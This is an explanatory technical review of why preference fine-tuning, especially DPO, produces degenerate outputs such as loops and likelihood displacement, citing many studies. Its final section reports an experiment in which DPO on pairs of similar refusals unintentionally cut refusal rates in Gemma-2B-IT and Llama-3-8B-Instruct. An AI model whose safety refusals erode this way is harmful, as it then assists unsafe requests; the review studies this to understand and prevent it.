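# Degenerate outputs after preference fine-tuning: causes, remedies and tests

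## What preference fine-tuning does, and which outputs count as degenerate

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers, and developers use it to make models more helpful, more accurate or safer. Afterwards, some models show faults that none of the compared answers had. They repeat a sentence until they reach the length limit, fail to stop, switch languages, or write the user's next message.

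In a typical case, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, trained small Chinese-language models to play the therapist in exercises for autistic children. In one test dialogue the child says that excavators have wings. A therapist should not confirm such a mistake, but a model that had only imitated example dialogues agreed with the child and carried on with follow-up questions. After preference fine-tuning, the model corrected the child but then asked "What type of machine is it?" repeatedly. Overall, for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, preference fine-tuning raised the share of answers that did not go along with the child from 58% to 87%. It also raised the repetition rate for four-item sequences from 0.98% to 4.13% and the average answer length from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens (the words and word-pieces in which a model reads and writes).

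### How a model scores a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

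The product of hundreds of token probabilities is tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token answer is about −1.7, in units called nats. Each further token lowers the sum, so a long answer has a low log-probability even when each token is highly probable. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to −10.5, or about one chance in 38,000. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if training makes one answer less probable, the others together become more probable by the same amount.

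Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers by raising their log-probability. It usually precedes preference fine-tuning. Its data contains only answers to copy and doesn't show which similar answers are bad. Lai and colleagues tried to fix their therapist model with a further round of SFT on good answers alone, which took it from 58% to 68%. Training on comparisons reached 87%. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose"). The judgment can come from people or other models.

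### Two routes from preference pairs to a tuned model

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on a simple assumption about judges, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A second stage then lets the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to maximise

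$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over the new model's answers, of the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model can drift toward answers whose scores mean little. It can also settle on a single high-scoring answer.

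RLHF is expensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, against two for the alternative that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective. For any reward $r$, the best possible model under that objective is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Solving for the reward gives

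$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

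$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls as $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ increases.

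The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one at −42, and training moves them to −45 and −60. The chosen response loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 18, so the margin between them widens by 13. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 6.5 nats and the rejected one had lost 6.5. Any loss that depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities and not on their level is a relative-likelihood objective.

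In DPO, $\beta$ scales the margin instead of multiplying an explicit penalty, so it determines how far the loss keeps widening the gap. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) treats a loss of this type as no longer widening the gap once the scaled margin reaches 5, where the weight on a pair has fallen to about 1% of its value at zero margin. By that criterion, the gap must reach 50 nats over the whole answer at $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, but only 10 nats at the 0.5 they used for summarising forum posts. A small $\beta$ therefore allows, and in effect requires, a larger departure from the reference model.

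This fading weight also protects DPO against runaway training. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with a cruder method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, without the weight. When asked to summarise a forum post, the model trained that way wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over.

### What the training data cover

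Reinforcement learning scores text that the model has just written, so a strange new pattern will appear in the sample and incur the penalty, whereas DPO uses only the two answers in each pair.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the tuned model gives these two answers the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero. A model that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss. The RLHF objective rules that model out, because it has an infinite penalty for giving any probability to an answer the reference model never writes.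 Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example proves that the DPO loss alone doesn't rule out such a model, but it doesn't show how often training produces one.

The third answer in this example is off-distribution: unlike the answers in the preference data, and improbable under the reference model.

How much of a model's behaviour the preference pairs cover depends on where the answers came from. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy answers come from other sources, such as human writers, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Reinforcement learning generates on-policy answers during training. Standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, so even if the model generated every answer in it, the data become steadily more off-policy as the model changes.

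Developers get the answers in preference pairs from different sources. *OLA* (2026), a study of models that reply in the wrong language when users mix two, drew both answers in each pair from the base model, on the reasoning that training has most effect on answers the model could really produce. Lai and colleagues took one answer from an existing therapist model and had GPT-4.1 create the other by rewriting it with as few changes as possible. Many developers reuse public datasets that another model wrote. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise fitting the reference model to the chosen responses first, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data but doesn't remove it.

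### Form, content and the borderline

Researchers on text generation tend to use "degeneration" almost only for repetition. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, applies the term to repetitive or generic sequences and to loops of locally probable words. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) adds low coherence. The faults that follow preference fine-tuning need a wider definition. Here, degenerate output means text whose form makes it fail as an answer, whatever its content. It loops, pads, uses the wrong language, does not stop, or writes the user's side of the conversation. Even a reader who had never heard of excavators could tell that something was wrong with the therapist model's repeated question.

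Faults of content, such as flattery or falsehood, are different from degeneration. An answer with these faults can be fluent, well organised and of sensible length, as the reply that accepted winged excavators was. Preference fine-tuning can also produce flattery, but judges may have preferred the flattering answer, so the data is the obvious cause to suspect. The loop can't be explained that way, because no judge preferred it.

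Verbosity and verbal tics are borderline cases. A long answer or a stock opening phrase may look normal by itself, and the fault shows only across hundreds of answers or in comparison with the same model before tuning. The therapist model's answers averaged 17.8 tokens after tuning, which would be terse almost anywhere else. That length counts as a symptom because the average was 9.5 before tuning, and because the share of answers with 30 tokens or more rose from 2% to 10%.

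Degenerate also means something different from off-distribution. A model can write an unusual answer that is good. A loop may start with something improbable, but *DharmaOCR* describes how each repetition makes the next one more probable, so after a few rounds the model assigns the looping text a high probability.

Six oddities recur in the literature:

- The chosen response becomes less probable while the preference loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that a model can minimise the DPO loss and still give every chosen response a probability near zero.
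- The model repeats a word, phrase or sentence. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the name "doom loops" for repetition that lasts until the output budget is gone.
- The answer is complete but the model writes on, because it does not produce the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes a chat model's answer.
- The model conducts a dialogue with itself. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, tuned Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 with a modified DPO loss and asked it a sum about apples; it answered correctly and then began a new question in the user's name.
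- Answers grow longer without gaining in substance.
- The answer arrives in the wrong language, or changes language midway. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found mixing in 77% of one reasoning model's answers to Chinese mathematics problems, though that is no evidence about DPO.

All of the visible symptoms can have causes other than preference fine-tuning. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* found degenerate text in 6.8% of answers from models prompted without their usual chat format, with rates of 1.9% for the DeepSeek family and 10.3% for Qwen. The *Jais 3* developers treated doom loops straight after SFT, using a form of preference training. Looping is evidence against a model's preference fine-tuning only if the model looped less before that training.

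### Inside the model and on the page

Researchers detect the fall in the chosen response's probability by feeding the model a fixed answer and reading off the probabilities, so users never see it. The other five oddities appear in text that the model writes. The fall might cause them, since both involve probability shifting in unwanted ways, but this hypothesis needs separate evidence.

Li and colleagues measured both ranking and writing in the same runs. They trained models to rank four candidate responses to driving situations, using a loss that compares average log-probability per token and pushes much harder than DPO does. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, learned to put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But when asked to write, it repeated the token "textt" in almost every sample, a failure that checking only the ranking would have missed.

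In their results for other models, a larger drop in the probability of the chosen responses did not consistently come with more degenerate samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 14.3 nats per token, and roughly a fifth of the samples degenerated. In Qwen2.5-14B it fell by only 3.9 nats per token, but 80% of the samples degenerated. In Gemma-2-9B the chosen responses became slightly *more* probable, yet 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". The Qwen comparison is rough because that run was three times as long as the other two, but Gemma and Llama-3.1 trained for the same number of steps. Li and colleagues regard likelihood displacement as routine and, by itself, harmless. When they ran ordinary DPO on Llama-2-7B with a general-purpose set of preference pairs, 3% of samples were degenerate at the usual training length and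 1% at three times that length.

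## Why the chosen response can become less likely

The fall in the chosen response's probability appeared in training logs before anyone had published an explanation. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, put records of his runs online in 2023. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) cites them as showing that chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, while tokens that appeared in neither became more probable. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) seems to be the first paper to report the fall, and it proposed an extra penalty to prevent it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) lists six papers from that year with the same observation and calls the effect "likelihood displacement". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among DPO's known failure modes, under the name "likelihood collapse".

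The early papers agreed that the chosen response can become less likely, but not on why. According to Razin and colleagues' summary, some attributed it to limited model capacity, some to the presence of many training examples or many tokens, and some to the SFT that comes before preference fine-tuning. The loss itself allows the chosen response's probability to fall even without any of these training conditions.

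### One equation for two probabilities

Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one at −52. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the DPO loss on the pair is log 2, or 0.693. Training then moves the two responses to −60 and −80. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (-10 + 28)\big) = -\log \sigma(1.8) \approx 0.153$$

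The chosen response has lost 10 nats of log-probability, making it about 22,000 times less likely than before. The rejected response has lost 28 nats, making it more than a trillion times less likely. The loss still improves because it depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, which has grown by 18 nats.

Many other endpoints give exactly the same loss:

| Chosen ends at | Rejected ends at | Loss | Chosen response is now |
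|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | −52 | 0.153 | about 66 million times more likely |
| −50 | −70 | 0.153 | as likely as before |
| −60 | −80 | 0.153 | about 22,000 times less likely |
| −150 | −170 | 0.153 | about 10⁴³ times less likely |

Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. *C2-DPO* (2025) likewise notes that each pair has two probabilities to learn, but minimising the loss gives only one equation, and its solutions include the case where both probabilities shrink towards zero.

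The chosen response also has more room to fall than to rise. Its log-probability can't exceed zero, so in the example it could gain at most 50 nats, but it can fall without limit. Guo and colleagues add that after pretraining and SFT both responses are far more probable than meaningless text, so both can fall a long way. Once the gap between their log-probabilities is wide enough, DPO gives the pair too little weight to raise either one again.

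Lowering the probability of the rejected response is often the quickest way to reduce the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, map the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the maximum if the rejected one stays at 0.1, reduces the loss only from 0.693 to 0.653. Cutting the rejected probability to 0.001 reduces the loss to 0.545, even if the chosen probability falls to 0.1.

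Such falls occur in practice and can be much larger than the one in the worked example. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) reports a case with two correct answers to an arithmetic problem about a printer, where DPO lowered the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5.

### Unequal pulls

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of the push on each answer. Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the model's current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s = \sigma(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$ for the weight that fades as the margin widens. Then

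$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta s}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta s}{\pi_l}$$

The signs are as desired, since the loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. But the pull on the rejected response is $\pi_w / \pi_l$ times as strong as the pull on the chosen one, and this ratio grows as training succeeds. In the worked example, it rises from 7.4 at the start to about 485 million at the end. When $\beta$ is below 1, as it usually is, the pull on the chosen response vanishes as $\pi_l$ approaches zero, while the pull on the rejected response grows without limit.

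Yan and colleagues use this ratio to explain DPO's weaknesses. They argue that the probability of the rejected response first drops sharply, and that training then degrades into suppressing that response, with little influence on the chosen one. Because two answers to the same prompt share many tokens and patterns, the chosen response tends to become less likely along with the rejected one, and the lost probability spreads over answers outside the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of the loss's gradient field, which had already found that DPO lowers the probability of disliked answers faster than it raises that of liked ones.

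The derivation is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Training does not adjust $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ directly. It adjusts the parameters, and the update is proportional to

$$\beta s \left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_w - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l\right)$$

In this form the two answers have equal weight. The imbalance appears only when the gradient is taken with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities, because even a large relative change to a tiny probability is a tiny absolute change. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues find that token-level gradients are of the same scale for both answers, but they maintain that the effect still matters for whole sequences. They also contrast DPO with training a separate reward model, where the gradients on the two scores are equal in size. But the gradients on DPO's implied rewards, $\beta\Delta_w$ and $\beta\Delta_l$, are also equal in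 size. The ratio alone therefore can't explain why the chosen answer becomes less likely, and the explanation must depend on what the two answers share.

The first experiment used a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. Four answers were chosen responses, four were rejected ones, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen and rejected answers each began with a probability of 0.12. The chosen answers became more likely at first but later declined, while the unseen answers gained. The effect was mildest when both chosen and rejected answers were probable from the start, which imitates on-policy data, and the best answer then peaked at a probability of about 0.6. Such a small experiment exaggerates the effect because it trains on the same few pairs for hundreds of passes, whereas real DPO usually makes one pass.

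The second experiment used Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model family, at 13 and 33 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues collected 5,826 pairs of answers to mathematics problems and varied the source of the chosen and rejected answers. The on-policy answers were the best and worst of eight attempts by the 33B model, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones were attempts by a weaker Qwen model. The table shows how the log-probabilities changed during DPO, in nats per token.

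| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The log-probability of the rejected response changed more than that of the chosen one in seven of the eight runs, as the theory predicts. The chosen response became less likely only in the two runs where both responses were on-policy, and more likely in the other six. A drop of 0.05 nats per token is not negligible, since it adds up to 15 nats over a 300-token solution. Yet the on-policy runs also produced the best math results. Across two test sets, the share of the 13B model's answers that received full marks from GPT-4 rose from 32.2% to 37.1%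 with on-policy training. With fully off-policy data it fell to 26.8%, although the chosen solutions had become more likely. For the 33B model, the share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with on-policy training and to 46.6% with fully off-policy training.

### When the reference model already imitates the chosen responses

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that under the usual recipe one should expect the fall. Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses first and then use the result as the reference model. Suppose that this SFT has worked perfectly, so that the chosen responses are distributed exactly like the reference model's own answers. Their average log-ratio is then

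$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models agree. The average therefore starts at zero, and any change to the model's answers pushes it below. (This divergence averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the tuned model's.)

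Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which match how often each is the chosen response. If training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1, the first answer's log-probability rises by 0.25 nats and the second's falls by 1.10. Weighted by how often each answer is chosen, the average change is −0.15 nats. Shifting probability the other way would also lower the average, because the reference model already fits the chosen responses as well as any model can.

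The identity is exact, but it assumes that the reference model perfectly matches the answers it was fine-tuned on. A second pass of SFT over the same answers would usually raise their log-probability, so the match is not perfect in practice. The result also concerns only the average, so individual chosen responses can still become more likely.

To test the idea, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses both declined while the gap between them widened. When they skipped SFT, the average log-ratio showed little trend. The log-ratio of the chosen responses stayed above zero, so these responses remained more probable than at the start.

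Razin and colleagues later found that the chosen response can become less likely even without SFT. They trained models on a single prompt, about whether the model would endorse a statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No". This removed the competition between examples and between tokens that earlier papers had identified as the cause. When training followed a round of SFT, the probability of the chosen token dropped by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point. In base models without SFT, it still dropped in all six combinations of model and token pair. The smallest drop was from 0.46 to 0.36, in Google's Gemma-2B, and the largest was from 0.99 to nearly zero, in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

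Each of these figures is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish, so they don't refute the SFT explanation. Without SFT, the chosen token typically started with a low probability, rose sharply early in training and then lost some of that gain. In the Llama case, its probability fell almost to zero midway through training but had recovered by step 100. In 48 of the 50 runs without SFT that Razin and colleagues counted, the chosen token ended among the three tokens whose probability had increased most since the start.

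So the two sets of results are compatible. Without SFT, a chosen response can lose probability while the training loss improves and still finish above its starting level, as the chosen summaries did in the Pythia run. SFT on the chosen responses probably makes a net drop in probability more likely, because it has already produced much of their possible gain before preference training begins.

### Answers that never appear in the data

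The KL argument concerns the probability of the chosen responses, but it doesn't establish which answers become more likely. A three-answer example from Xu and colleagues shows that these can be answers outside the data. In it, a model minimises the DPO loss while giving the chosen answer a probability of 0.1 and an answer outside the data a probability of 0.9.

Xu and colleagues prove that every model RLHF can produce from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. They use the example to show that the reverse is false. The model in the example minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because RLHF's KL penalty covers whatever the model writes.

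With a real language model, the KL penalty discourages such an outcome without forbidding it, whereas DPO has no such barrier. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer a probability of one in a million. The model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 then has a KL divergence of about 12.2 nats, against 0.7 for a model that always gives the chosen answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 1.22 and 0.07. A reward model could outweigh this difference only by mistakenly scoring the third answer at least 1.3 points above the chosen one.

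Xu and colleagues also checked whether training reaches such solutions. They trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one best response and the preference dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO gave several uncovered responses a higher probability than the reference model did, raising one from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same data also scored some uncovered responses too highly. But when they used it for reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, the KL penalty kept those responses improbable and the network learned the best responses.

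This test shows probability drifting toward unseen answers in a network small enough to inspect completely. It is weaker evidence that the chosen response becomes less likely, because the probability an unseen answer gains can come entirely from the rejected response.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the narrow coverage of preference data, and two later analyses support them. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO and RLHF perform equally well if the data are unlimited and come from the reference model, and if both the language model and the reward model are flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. Under these conditions, every answer that the reference model can write eventually appears in a comparison, so there are no unseen answers for probability to move to. To show how the methods differ with limited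 data, Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. Given $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to roughly $k \log d / n$. However, DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the language model can represent people's preferences but the reward model is too simple to do so.

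Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss itself. They show that, averaged over all possible comparisons, the loss has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often it wins. The second keeps the model close to the reference. This second term doesn't depend on which answer won, so one could compute it over every possible answer, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. There it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so raising or lowering both by the same amount doesn't change it.

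Restoring the second term in full removes this freedom. At the optimum, if one exists, all unseen answers have the same ratio of new to old probability, while the chosen response has a higher ratio and the rejected one a lower ratio. With a single pair, the chosen response must therefore become more likely, because its ratio is the highest, and if every ratio were below one, the new probabilities would add up to less than one. The full term is impossible to compute for a language model, since it covers every text the model could write, so developers need an approximation.

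### What the loss permits and what training does

These arguments all describe which models have a low loss, or which way the loss pushes a model in an idealised setting. But training starts from a particular model and takes a limited number of small steps, so it may never come near the strange solutions that the loss permits. Predicting whether the chosen response will become less likely therefore requires tracking how these steps change the model.

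Razin and colleagues derive the exact condition for training on one pair in very small steps. The chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_w\right\|^2 - \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_w,\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l \right\rangle$$

The first term is the direct effect of training the model to make the chosen response more likely. The second, an inner product, measures how much the parameter changes that make the rejected response less likely also affect the chosen one. If the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways, the second term can exceed the first, and the chosen response becomes less likely. Which term is larger depends on the network and the two responses, particularly on how similar their internal representations are, rather than on the DPO formula.

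The same paper proves that DPO cannot lower the probability of the chosen response in one setting. The setting has a single prompt with one-token answers, and the model's internal representation of the prompt is frozen, so training changes only the final layer, which converts the representation into token probabilities. The chosen token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to $1 - \pi_w + \pi_l$, which is never negative. Its probability therefore cannot fall, even though the loss is the same as before and still permits both probabilities to shrink towards zero. When Razin and colleagues trained whole models on one-token answers, the chosen token's probability did fall.

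## Where the lost probability goes

Other answers gain whatever probability the chosen response loses. Whether this matters depends on which ones. If a model moves from "It is in Paris" to "It's in Paris", no user will notice. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic when they are much worse. By this definition, almost any displacement on a mathematics problem is catastrophic, because few answers are correct.

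Razin and colleagues attribute the lost probability to preference pairs whose two answers are too similar, while Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute it to rejected responses that were already improbable.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues saw both kinds of displacement in their one-token experiments, which asked models whether they would endorse a statement. In the most striking case after SFT, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open research model, to prefer "No" over "Never". Both answers reject the statement, but training made the model more likely to endorse it. By step 5 of 100, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight runs with a steadily falling loss.

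The reversal had ended by step 25. "Yes" had left the top three in every run, and "no" with a leading space had the largest gain, 0.90. A model's vocabulary lists "No", "no" and "no" with a leading space as separate tokens. The displacement had therefore become benign, because the probability of the exact token that training was meant to favour could fall from 0.85 to 0.01 while the model still answered in the negative.

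The other two models reversed less. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each reached the top three in only one of five runs at step 5, and in none by step 25. In Gemma-2B, trained on the same pair as OLMo, "Yeah" reached the top three in one run of ten, and "yes" in two, with a tiny gain. Even a brief reversal could matter, because ordinary preference fine-tuning makes few passes over each prompt and might stop before the reversal ends.

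The reversal seen with DPO also occurs with IPO, whose loss targets a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO at a tenth of the learning rate. In all ten OLMo runs, "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25, but "no" had overtaken it by step 100.

### How two similar answers can favour a third

The last layer of a language model holds an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network condenses the text so far into a single hidden vector, $h$. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its output vector with $h$, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

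Training on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The score of any token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

When the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference, and what remains can point towards a token with a quite different meaning.

In an invented example with two coordinates, the first separates denial from assent and the second measures how emphatic a denial is. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0, -1)$, the direction of less emphatic denial, and "Yes" lies furthest in that direction.

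| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, 2) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 22 times as likely, so the preference loss has improved. But most of the probability that "No" and "Never" lost has gone to "Yes".

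The example leaves out that training also adjusts the output vectors, which always pushes the chosen token's probability up. That probability falls only when the change in $h$ lowers it by more, so it cannot fall when $h$ is frozen.

Razin and colleagues measured these vectors for six combinations of model and token pair. In all six, the part of the difference perpendicular to the chosen token's output vector was longer than the part along it, so unrelated tokens could gain probability. But this measurement predicts severity poorly. The most lopsided case was "No" against "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the perpendicular part was 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, yet tokens meaning "yes" seldom rose. In OLMo-1B, where "Yes" rose most, the figures were 2.26 and 1.62.

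### Scoring how similar a pair is

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score's two terms are proxies for those in the exact condition for a single pair, which subtracts the direct benefit of training on the chosen response from the overlap between the two responses. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability.

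The formula rests on two simplifications. The derivation treats every hidden vector as if training could adjust it freely, although in a real network they all depend on the same parameters. It also replaces each of a set of coefficients with 1. Across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, a little over 69% of these coefficients were positive, so this gives the wrong sign for a sizeable minority.

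The score nevertheless worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by their CHES score. They took 512 pairs from each of five places in the ranking: the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They trained a model with DPO on each subset separately. In every model, the higher the subset's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. On the lowest-scoring subset, the chosen responses became more likely. Results on AlpacaFarm, another public dataset, were similar.

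Two other measures, edit distance and a comparison of only the two answers' final hidden vectors, failed the same test. *Smaug* had linked edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, to likelihood displacement. With subsets selected by either measure, the chosen responses became more likely almost everywhere in the ranking, and the few declines were small.

Length may explain part of the score's success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive. In the extreme case where all hidden vectors are the same unit vector, a pair with $m$ tokens in the chosen response and $n$ in the rejected one scores $m(n-m)$. A 100-token chosen response paired with a 200-token rejected one then scores 10,000, and swapping the lengths gives −20,000, regardless of content.

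Real pairs show the same pattern. One of Llama's ten highest-scoring pairs was an arithmetic problem about birdhouses, with 210 tokens in the chosen solution and 425 in the rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token stub. Razin and colleagues didn't include length alone among the rival measures, but they defined a version of CHES that divides each sum by its number of tokens and used it to filter data.

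### Training that undid refusals

The clearest damage from displacement occurred in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them to refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers per prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

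Since both models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama. The rate fell similarly on unseen prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

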